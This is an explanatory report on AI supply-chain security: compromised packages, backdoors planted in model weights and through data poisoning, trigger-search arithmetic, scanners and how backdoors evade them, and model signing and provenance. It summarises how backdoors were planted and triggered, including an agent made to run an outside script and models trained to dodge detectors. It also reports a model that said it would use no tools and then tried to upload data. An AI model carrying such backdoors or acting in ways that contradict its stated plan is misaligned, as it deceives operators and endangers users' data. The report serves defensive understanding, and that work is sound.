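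After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to return to version 1.82.6 or earlier, and then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Versions 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 were free of TeamPCP's malware, but anyone running the proxy on either one still had the SQL injection flaw. Returning to an older version removes code that attackers added later, but it doesn't fix vulnerabilities that the developers hadn't yet found.

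PyPI recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. That would have protected users from both attacks on LiteLLM, since PyPI withdrew the malicious versions within hours. A cooldown would also delay urgent fixes, so PyPI advises companies to combine it with a vulnerability scanner and let security fixes through at once. The retailer then has to trust that a release that looks like a security fix is one.

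vLLM, the program the retailer would probably use to run its model, had a flaw in 2025 that came from a change in another library. vLLM let callers send a prompt as ready-made numbers instead of text, and it read those numbers with PyTorch's loader. PyTorch 2.8 stopped checking by default whether certain compactly stored grids were consistent. A caller could then send a grid with positions outside the memory set aside for it, and vLLM would write past the end. This could crash the server and might have let the attacker run code on it (CVE-2025-62164). vLLM's developers repaired it in version 0.11.1.

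SQL injection and memory corruption are decades-old types of vulnerability. For each, an administrator could look up the vulnerability's identifier, compare version numbers and install a patched version. CISA's officials wanted security for AI to work the same way.

### Real incidents by route

Lee told Help Net Security that most active supply-chain incidents affect developers' ordinary workflows and open-source package repositories, while tampered weights "live primarily in security research and conference demonstrations". He gives no figures, and he was answering a question about his own customers. He also has a commercial interest, because he recommends dividing a company's network into isolated segments and his company sells products that do this. Segmentation helps against malware that spreads from a developer's machine but does little about a model that gives wrong answers. He does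 warn, however, that the discovery of a single campaign could make tampered weights a practical problem overnight.

Other accounts fit his description. Trend Micro concluded that the March campaign did not specifically target AI and reached LiteLLM through developers' tools. In ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, Cory Michal, the security chief of the software company AppOmni, similarly called the attack a software supply-chain compromise and not just an abuse of model behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes a 2022 attack on preview builds of PyTorch, and PyPI analysed another earlier attack, on the image-recognition library Ultralytics. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the library for using Mistral's models, in a campaign that also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages.

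| When | What carried the malicious code | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PyTorch preview builds | A public package with the same name as a private one |
| Disclosed February 2024 | About 100 models on Hugging Face | Code inside model files |
| 2024 | Ultralytics | Package on PyPI |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Package on PyPI |
| May 2026 | mistralai 2.4.6 | Package on PyPI |
| October 2026 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Package on PyPI and container images |

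Five of the six cases came through packages, and none depended on behaviour planted in weights. The Hugging Face models don't fit neatly into Lee's division, because the attack arrived in a model but worked by running ordinary code, which a data-only format would have stopped. These cases suggest that CISA's officials were right about which attacks would be common, but six well-known cases aren't a representative sample, and they leave out incidents that companies dealt with quietly. In an IBM report quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, 13 percent of organisations reported an AI-related breach, but that figure doesn't show how the attackers got in.

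Such lists can also mix attacks with demonstrations. Under "real incidents", Infosecurity Magazine includes a 2023 case in which researchers altered a popular open model to give false information on certain prompts, then uploaded it to a public repository to show that this was possible. Strangers could have downloaded the model, but the case is not evidence that criminals use the method.

The larger difficulty is that some attacks are much harder to detect than others. The March malware crashed a computer, left files with recognisable names and sent data to an unfamiliar address, yet nobody reported it for 79 minutes. A backdoor in a model's weights produces none of these signs. It might appear only as an occasional odd reply, which the retailer's staff would attribute to the model's ordinary errors.

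As a hypothetical example, if each poisoned model in use had a 5 percent chance of being discovered, independently of the others, the chance that all ten of ten such models would go undiscovered would be 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 percent. For a hundred models, it would be about 0.6 percent. Having no discoveries on record would therefore be unsurprising if ten poisoned models were in use, but very surprising if there were a hundred. This holds only if 5 percent is about right, and nobody has measured the real rate.

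Such attacks are hard to find, but there is also reason to expect few of them. Stolen cloud credentials are useful to almost any criminal, and the October thieves were trying theirs out the same day. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model has to wait for a company to deploy it, get the trigger into the model's input and profit from the result. In most settings this is a poor way to make money, though it is a better one where a model reads emails from strangers and can pay refunds.

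## Hidden behaviour in model weights and whether testing can find it

The furniture retailer could refuse pickle files, pin every package and still install a model that somebody has trained to misbehave. CISA's officials want engineers to test AI much as they test other software. How much this protects an organisation that deploys a third-party model depends on whether testing can reveal how the model will behave.

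### What a backdoor is

A backdoor pairs a trigger with a payload. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) uses "payload" to mean the behaviour the attacker chose. At the retailer, the trigger might be the phrase "heron lamp, east window" in an email, and the payload might be a call to the refund function.

The usual definition has two conditions. Let f be the clean model and f′ the altered one. Let x be an ordinary input whose right answer is y, and let τ(x) be the same input with the trigger added. Then f′ has a backdoor with target t if, for some small ε and δ:

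- P(f′(x) = y) ≥ P(f(x) = y) − ε
- P(f′(τ(x)) = t) ≥ 1 − δ

The first condition limits how much accuracy the altered model may lose on ordinary inputs. The second requires the model to give the attacker's answer nearly every time the trigger is present. Researchers call the probability of this the attack success rate, and in practice they also use the term "backdoor" when the rate is only about half. Language models perform tasks with no single right answer, such as replying to an email, so a person or a second model has to judge whether each output counts as a success.

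A successful backdoor must leave the model able to pass the buyer's accuracy test. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed this was possible in *BadNets* (2017) by planting backdoors in image classifiers. The altered classifiers matched the best available ones on normal pictures, passed standard validation and had the same structure as unaltered ones. When someone unknowingly adapted one to a new task, the backdoor survived and still caused a significant drop in accuracy.

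A backdoor is a learned pattern in the model like any other. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied a harmless example, in which a fixed sequence of tokens made a language model continue an English text in French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many directions that people can examine one by one. Some directions responded to the trigger, others carried a signal onward through the model, and others followed the language of the output. The directions that detected the trigger best did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain signal-carrying directions suppressed the French or German, and activating some directions produced it without the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, whereas the retailer would have to find the relevant directions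 without knowing what they respond to.

### What it takes to plant one

An attacker doesn't need access to a model if she can get documents into its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up less than two millionths of the training text. Earlier work had assumed instead that an attacker would have to control some percentage of the data, which would put the largest models out of most attackers' reach.

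In the main experiments, the trigger only made the model produce gibberish, which is easier to teach a model than approving a refund or leaking a password. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for much larger models or more complicated behaviour. An attacker on the open web would also have to get her documents past the builder's filters. But Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, and someone who publishes an altered copy of a model chooses that data herself.

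Fine-tuning can plant hidden behaviour in a model with only a few examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. After ten poisoned examples, her model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on the machine. The test cost less than $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

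Researchers at another security company, ProjectDiscovery, altered Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. According to Help Net Security, they then ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for coding agents, and it handed over the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. They believe "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor. A single altered model can't establish this about the security tools companies commonly use, but the claim is plausible for tools that look for malicious code.

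AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor triggered by a concept rather than a fixed phrase. The model has to recognise the concept from many small cues in the text, so defenders have no fixed string to search for. The researcher planted the backdoor in five well-known open models with one small fine-tune each, and reports the same outcome in every model he validated. He also found concept triggers harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue.

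An attacker can also edit the weights directly. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft changed ten neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer through typed commands, and used it as an agent to repair a server program. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that the agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which triggered the model to issue a command to download and run an outside script. Servers often produce that error, so the trigger can appear without a customer typing anything. Papailiopoulos had chosen neurons that are almost never active in normal use, so changing them hardly affected the model's other behaviour.

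### BadEngram and the size of a change

A harmful change to a model can be small. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, by changing 0.019 percent of its parameters.

They used a component that only some recent models have, which includes a large table of learned values in addition to the ordinary weights. Short runs of tokens in the input determine which values the model fetches, and a gate sets how strongly those values affect the rest of the calculation. A trigger is a short run of tokens, so it fetches the same values whatever text surrounds it. The researchers left the table and the main body of the model alone and changed only the parameters that transform the fetched values and feed them in.

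The payload was obedience. With the trigger, the model was supposed to comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The researchers trained a separate copy for each of two standard sets of such requests and measured how often the model gave harmful help:

| Requests | Altered, with trigger | Altered, no trigger | Original, with trigger | Original, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
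| HarmBench (115) | 47.8% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| AdvBench (50) | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Another language model judged the answers, and a person who reviewed the 165 answers given with the trigger disagreed with two of its judgements. Without the trigger, the altered model was no more likely to give harmful help than the original, so a buyer who tested its refusals would have found nothing wrong. One altered copy answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly and the original answered 87, a difference that could easily be chance.

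A success rate of about half is well short of the near-certainty in the formal definition, but it may be enough for an attacker who can resend the request. In a much smaller model that the researchers built for the purpose, the backdoor worked 96.6 percent of the time. When they closed the gates while the trigger passed through, the rate fell to 0.32 percent, which confirms that the attack ran through the memory. They did not repeat that test in the Qwen model. Fogel and colleagues set out to show that such a backdoor is possible, and they do not estimate how common it might be.

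### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose the retailer's engineer suspects a three-token trigger and decides to test every possible sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences. At a thousand tests a second, testing them all would take about 4,000 years. Each additional token multiplies that time by 50,000. The poisoned language models in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), a report on a US intelligence research programme, had triggers of five to twenty words.

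A tester doesn't need the exact trigger to find a backdoor, because backdoors tend to respond to other inputs too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted ones also drew harmful answers. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in small add-ons to image generators, most fragments of the trigger and most tokens with a similar internal representation could set off the backdoor.

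The search can be much shorter if near misses also trigger the hidden behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that any of 100 tokens would work in each of the three positions. A million sequences would then work, or one in every 125 million, and the engineer, guessing at random at the same speed, would hit one in about a day and a half on average. She would still have to recognise the payload when it appeared. The search is hopeless only if the attacker has been careful, for instance by training the model to ignore near misses.

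Most companies would run the model on realistic inputs and count the mistakes, and would never search for triggers. If the model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so a company that sees no failures in n tests can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below this value.

If the retailer tests 3,000 old emails and finds no bad reply, the failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. At a thousand emails a day, that could still mean about one bad reply a day. This estimate holds only if the tests are independent, so 3,000 complaints about the same wobbly table would not count as 3,000 tests.

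The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the test inputs. If none of the old emails mentions a heron lamp, the 3,000 successes don't show how the system will handle one that does. Engineers can often accept this limit for accidental faults, because future inputs are mostly like past ones. But an attacker chooses her input because it is unlike past ones, so the system might fail on one in a billion emails from ordinary customers and on 99 percent of hers.

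Microsoft and NVIDIA write in their joint paper, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Testing establishes even less than that, since it shows only how the model behaves on the inputs somebody tried.

Ordinary testing can still catch a carelessly designed backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers trained agents to leak data when certain combinations of ordinary words appeared. The triggers worked more than 94 percent of the time, and the agents' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1 percent. But with a two-word trigger, the backdoor also went off by mistake on 0.2 to 0.3 percent of 5,000 general queries, depending on the model. At 0.3 percent, a thousand such queries would have a 95 percent chance of setting it off at least once. Longer triggers reduced the rate to 0.1 percent, so the same chance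 would require about 3,000 queries. Testers would also have to watch the agent's tool calls, because they might miss the leak if they graded only the written answers.

Other triggers depend on conditions that a tester may never create. The TrojAI report describes a composite backdoor that needs one phrase in the standing instructions and another in the user's message. If an engineer at the retailer always tests with her own instructions, and they lack the attacker's phrase, she could send every possible email without setting off the backdoor. It wouldn't activate in operation under those instructions either, so the attacker has to guess what an unknown customer's instructions will say. The trigger can also be a date, as TechRadar notes, so a test in June won't reveal a backdoor set to activate in December.

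### A backdoor that waits for the customer

Suppose the retailer also wants to sort customers' photographs of damaged furniture. It could download a general image classifier and adapt it by visual prompt learning, which leaves every weight unchanged. The prompt in this method is a border of pixels, not written text. The retailer's engineer trains the border, and the program adds it to each photograph to steer the model towards the new task.

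In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that needs both the border and a trigger, in this case a small white square in the corner of the picture. They imitated the customer's adaptation in advance and trained the model to respond only to the combination. Before adaptation, the altered model gave the attacker's answer for 0.10 percent of pictures with the square on its original task, the same rate as a clean model. After adaptation, a ResNet50 model gave the attacker's answer for 97 to 99 percent of pictures with the square across three tasks.

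When the researchers adapted ResNet50 to sort pictures of animals and vehicles, the version with the backdoor got 91 percent right and the clean one only 52 percent, because the attackers had already trained theirs on similar pictures. A buyer who compared the two on that task would probably have picked the one with the backdoor. However, its accuracy on the original task had fallen from 76 to 72 percent, which a suspicious buyer could have noticed by repeating the published test.

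The researchers then tried six published defences, three that detect backdoors and three that try to remove them:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each answer and flags an unusual one | Rated all six altered models clean |
| ABS | Stimulates neurons and looks for any that force one answer | Rated all six altered models clean |
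| MNTD | Trains 50 classifiers on examples of clean and backdoored models | 98 to 100% of the classifiers flagged the two BiT models, 2 to 40% flagged the four ResNets |
| NAD | Retrains the model on clean data | The attack on ResNet50 still worked 99% of the time |
| CLP | Cuts suspicious parts out of the network | Stopped the attack, but accuracy fell from 78 to 52% |
| D-BR | Trains the model further to remove the backdoor | Failed to remove it, and accuracy fell to 14% |

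Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the clean results to the backdoor being dormant during the scan, which takes place before the customer has activated anything. This can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues ran the three detectors on models they had already adapted. The retailer therefore can't rely solely on scanning the model after adapting it. The researchers also ran the detectors only on altered models, so MNTD's success with BiT is hard to judge without knowing how many clean models it would have flagged.

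BadBone requires the attacker to know roughly what the customer will use the model for, and the customer to follow the attacker's instructions for matching the model's old categories to the new ones. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and then adapted the model to animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79 percent of the time. But the model classified only 11.5 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, barely better than guessing among ten categories, so a customer would have rejected it. The experiments cover only image classifiers, and Help Net Security found no record of the attack in deployed systems.

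### What scanners can find

A better way to look for a backdoor is to use information that ordinary testing ignores, and open-weight models provide plenty of it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) explains how the scanner works.

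Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner exploits this by getting the model to produce text from memory and picking out suspicious strings. It then puts each string into a prompt and checks for two signs of a real trigger. The first is that the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which tokens influence which others, falls on the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt. The second is that the output becomes less random, because a model can normally continue a text in many ways but a trigger with a fixed payload leaves it only one. The scanner scores each string on these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

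*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed payload (87.8 percent) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the payload was insecure code that could take many forms, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

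This is much better than the search through 1.25 × 10¹⁴ sequences would lead one to expect. But zero false alarms in 13 models is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as before, the true rate could be as high as about 21 percent. (The shortcut 3/n gives 23 percent, because it is only accurate for larger numbers.)

Even a low false-alarm rate would cause trouble for a repository that scans every model it hosts. Suppose that ten in 10,000 models have a backdoor and that the scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. It would find about nine of the ten but also flag about 100 clean models, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real, and someone would have to investigate every alarm. The scanner would be more useful to the retailer, which has only one model to check. On the same assumptions, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000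 to about one in 8,000. However, the one-in-1,000 figure is made up, and the improvement applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test.

Other backdoors may leave much fainter traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a style of writing, an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether the backdoor would surface through memorisation, as Microsoft's method requires. Only one text was related to the trigger, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so an investigator might or might not have picked out the right clue. The test covered one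 backdoor and only the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but all the later steps depend on the candidates from that step.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that an attacker who knows how a detector works can train a backdoor to evade it, for instance by teaching the model not to respond to approximate triggers. Nobody has measured how the 87.8 percent would change against an attacker who had read Microsoft's paper. The scanners for pickle files had the same problem, but there the retailer could switch to a file format without instructions, and it has no equivalent option for weights.

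Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) claims that the industry lacks tools to detect tampering or backdoors in models reliably. Microsoft's results show that this is too pessimistic for fixed triggers with fixed payloads in models of moderate size. The claim is still fair for backdoors triggered by concepts or dates, and for those with varied payloads. Semgrep also calls for independent auditors, but they would face the same technical limits unless they had access to the training data.

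Access matters in any case. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it can't examine a hosted service whose provider keeps the weights private.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Detectors have so far failed against particular backdoors, but those failures don't show whether a better detector would succeed. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors will escape every efficient detector if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true. The paper has two main results, which differ in what the investigator can examine.

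The first concerns an investigator who can only send inputs and read outputs, like the customer of a hosted service. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can check. A malicious supplier can take any classifier and add a check that looks for a valid signature hidden in the small details of the input. If it finds one, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly like the original.

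An investigator who found an input on which the two classifiers differ would have forged a signature, which by assumption no efficient method can do. Any set of tests that a computer could finish in a reasonable time would therefore have only a negligible chance of finding a difference. Testers also can't rely on near matches to activate the backdoor, because an almost correct signature is invalid. A victim who catches one triggered input can't use it to create others.

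This result does not cover an investigator who can inspect the model's internals, because she might see the part that checks signatures. In the second result, an investigator who has all the weights and the training data still can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. But the proof works only for certain simple kinds of model, chiefly one that learns from random Fourier features, in which the builder draws random numbers and then trains a single layer on top of them. The attacker trains honestly on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof also needs a stronger assumption, that a particular problem about high-dimensional lattices is hard to solve.

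Nobody has proved the second result for the large language models that companies download, so it doesn't mean that Microsoft's scanner must fail or that the backdoors people actually plant are undetectable. Most attackers would fine-tune a model on a few poisoned examples, which leaves the sort of traces the scanner uses.

The result of Goldwasser and colleagues is more troubling for a buyer than Rice's theorem, which Spring and Bawa cited in their defence of ordinary testing. Despite Rice's theorem, an honest programmer can usually write a program that others can check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in any classifier that customers can only query, and the queries won't reveal it. Customers of a hosted model therefore have to trust the supplier, however much they test the model.

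### Weaknesses nobody planted

Testing works better on accidental weaknesses. For example, anyone with a collection of known attacks can test whether a model is unusually easy to hijack.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and put malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average twelve times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

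The retailer would want these figures before connecting a model to its order database, and testing whether the model replies politely would not have produced them. They are not evidence that DeepSeek planted anything, because a developer that spends less on resisting attacks would get the same result. The figures are a year old and describe models that DeepSeek has since replaced. Because such a test uses known attacks, its results are only a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

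The evaluator has a stake in the comparison too. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* describes an informal American strategy of encouraging doubts about Chinese models. It also reports that in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. The measurements could still be accurate, and sceptics can repeat them because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

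Insecure code is another accidental weakness. In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University had GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, write 1,689 programs for situations in which security mistakes are common. About 40 percent had vulnerabilities. Copilot had learned from public code, which is full of such mistakes. Today's models are far better programmers, so the figure is out of date. But accidental vulnerabilities would still make Paxton-Fear's backdoor hard to recognise, because a reviewer who finds a vulnerable line in a model's code can correct the line without learning whether somebody taught the model to write it.

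Qwen3.8-Flash-Next raised the same doubt in October 2026. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds competing models, had asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. According to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

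Outside researchers thought the behaviour was more likely an accident than espionage. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated environments, and if Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Critics also objected that Cohere had typed the start of a network command and let the model complete it, which made the model more likely to fill in a familiar address. Cohere replied that the model had made the original attempt without such help, and it published its records so others could check. It admitted that it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

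Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing something that rare at least once, and few buyers test on that scale. Cohere calculated that a service performing ten million actions a week could still produce up to 100 such attempts in that time.

Ivan Zhang, one of Cohere's founders, advises companies to treat an open model like any program downloaded from the internet. In this case, the advice works even if nobody knows what the model's builder intended. If the retailer's server can connect only to the order database, the payment service and the mail service, an upload to Beijing fails whether or not Alibaba planned it. The restriction doesn't block a refund, because refunds go through a connection the retailer has to leave open.

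## What signatures, provenance records and bills of materials establish

Since testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to establish where a model came from before they look at how it behaves. Software makers can already document a program's origin by signing it, recording how they built it and listing what went into it. They can do the same for model files. However, an outsider who doubts a program's maker can often check by rebuilding the program from its source code, and a comparable check is rarely possible for models.

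### Checking one downloaded model

Suppose the furniture retailer's engineer downloads a 14-gigabyte model and wants to know whether it is the one its builder released. Before publishing the model, the builder ran each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into a 256-bit number called a hash. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool lists every file's path and hash in a manifest. The builder then signed the manifest with a secret key and published the signature with the model.

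The engineer's computer hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature with the builder's public key. If somebody at the repository had altered ten neurons, the hash of the weights file would not match the manifest. If they had changed the manifest as well, the signature check would fail, because they don't have the builder's secret key.

An attacker who replaces a model's manifest can sign the new one with his own key. According to *Sentry* (2025), a signature usually comes bundled with the certificate or public key needed to check it, so a valid signature alone doesn't show who made it. The engineer checking the model also has to specify whose signature she expects, and the command-line tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* asks for this identity. If she has followed a link to an imitation and enters the imitator's name, the check will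 succeed.

Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign their work without having to guard a secret key for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a key valid for only a few minutes. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how users then verify the signature through Rekor, a public log. Publishers can also monitor the log for signatures made by others in their name.

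A successful signature check proves that the model file is exactly what the signer signed, but not that nobody tampered with the training. A builder who planted a backdoor could still sign the model, and so could a builder who didn't know that somebody had poisoned the training data.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files. A template tells the serving program how to combine the standing instructions with a customer's email. An attacker who adds a sentence to the template can change the model's answers without touching a signed file. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would prevent this, but open repositories rarely work that way because people expect to edit templates.

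### How many publishers sign their models

The main scheme for signing models is the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Model Signing specification. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it on behalf of Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works with any model format, and publishers can sign with either Sigstore or their own keys. NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 for all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model repository, Kaggle, has adopted it too.

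Signing was rare on Hugging Face in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million changes that publishers made to models there that year. Publishers had signed about 1,240 of them, or 0.1 percent, and Hugging Face could verify only 296 of those signatures. These signatures cover individual changes, so they are weaker than a signature on a complete model. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026, so the effect of the newer scheme is unknown.

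Hugging Face could probably get most publishers to sign by requiring signatures. Maven Central, the main repository for Java packages, requires them, and 97.1 percent of its files had one in 2023, though more than a quarter of Maven Central's signatures failed verification, mostly because of expired or missing keys. When PyPI stopped encouraging signatures in 2018, signing there fell. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no effect on signing rates from famous attacks such as SolarWinds or from new government standards.

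Infosecurity Magazine published advice to block any model without a verifiable signature. If signing is still nearly as rare as it was in 2023, a company following this advice would have few models on Hugging Face to choose from. For an unsigned model, the retailer can at least record the hash of its first download. It can then detect any later change, but it won't know whether the first copy was genuine.

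Somebody also has to check the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing them when a server downloads a model is still a manual job. If the retailer's server fetches the model at every restart, the engineer's check in March doesn't cover the file that arrives in June. Checking also takes time. At a gigabyte a second, hashing the retailer's model takes 14 seconds, but hashing a one-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that each transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature.

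### Records of how somebody made a model

An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file. The best-known framework for attestations is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which sets levels of rigour for software makers to reach. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories*, a SLSA record contains the identity of the build service, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used.

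Suppose the retailer pays a contractor to fine-tune its model. The provenance record could identify the cloud service that ran the training, the script it used, and the hashes of the base model (A), the dataset (B) and the resulting file (C). The retailer can check A against the original builder's release, B against the customer letters it gave the contractor, and C against the file it received. If the contractor added ten examples of its own, B will not match, provided the service recorded the data it actually used.

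The two attacks on LiteLLM show where provenance records help. In March, the attackers uploaded their versions directly to PyPI. If the company had been publishing records from its build service, a customer who required one would probably have rejected those versions. In October, the attackers ran the company's real pipeline, so a record naming that pipeline as the builder would have been correct.

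### Rebuilding a program and retraining a model

An outsider can check the build record of an ordinary program by rebuilding it from its source code and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, come out identical in Debian's rebuild tests. Rebuilding the update could have exposed the SolarWinds attack. The attackers inserted their code while the company's systems were building the update, so a build on a clean machine would have given a different result.

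Liu and Tsai applied the idea to compressed models. People who run a model on their own computers often use a copy that someone other than the builder has compressed, storing most weights in about four bits each. The builder's signature on the original doesn't cover that copy. The person who compressed it can sign it, even if they are dishonest. To find out whether the copy is faithful, somebody has to compress the original again and compare the results.

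Of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 qualified for analysis, and none contained enough information for an exact rebuild. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them, but no repository had a full description of the computer and software settings used to produce the file, and the file format has no field for them.

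Those settings matter because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations in one step and rounds at the end, it gets 0.0088. Real processors keep many more digits, but only some combine the steps. The compression program picks a scale for each block of weights by comparing results that may be very close, so a small rounding difference can change which scale it picks. Two machines can therefore produce different files from the same original without any tampering.

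Most of this gap comes from poor record-keeping. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed more than most and tried to rebuild two files from each. The published information was enough to rebuild only one of the eight. When they added the setting that controls rounding and a list of how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the originals exactly on standard PC processors. Fixing the rounding had no measurable effect on quality in their test. They couldn't recreate one publisher's calibration file, which estimates how much each weight matters, even from the same text and the stated software version, so publishers would have to supply that file.

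The match must be exact, because a checker who accepts the differences that honest machines produce also lets an attacker hide changes, up to about two million small edits in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. By slightly altering the numbers for a single word, Liu and Tsai made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and their statistical checks missed it. Even an exact match shows only that the compression was done honestly. If the original has a backdoor, an honest rebuild will reproduce it, and researchers have made originals that misbehave only after compression.

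A retrained model is much harder to compare with the original than a recompressed one. In Business Today, the three academics write that two runs of the same training procedure on the same hardware produce different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. Training starts from random numbers and processes the texts in a random order. A graphics processor may also add up thousands of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Each small difference affects the next adjustment of the weights, so the differences between the two models grow over many steps.

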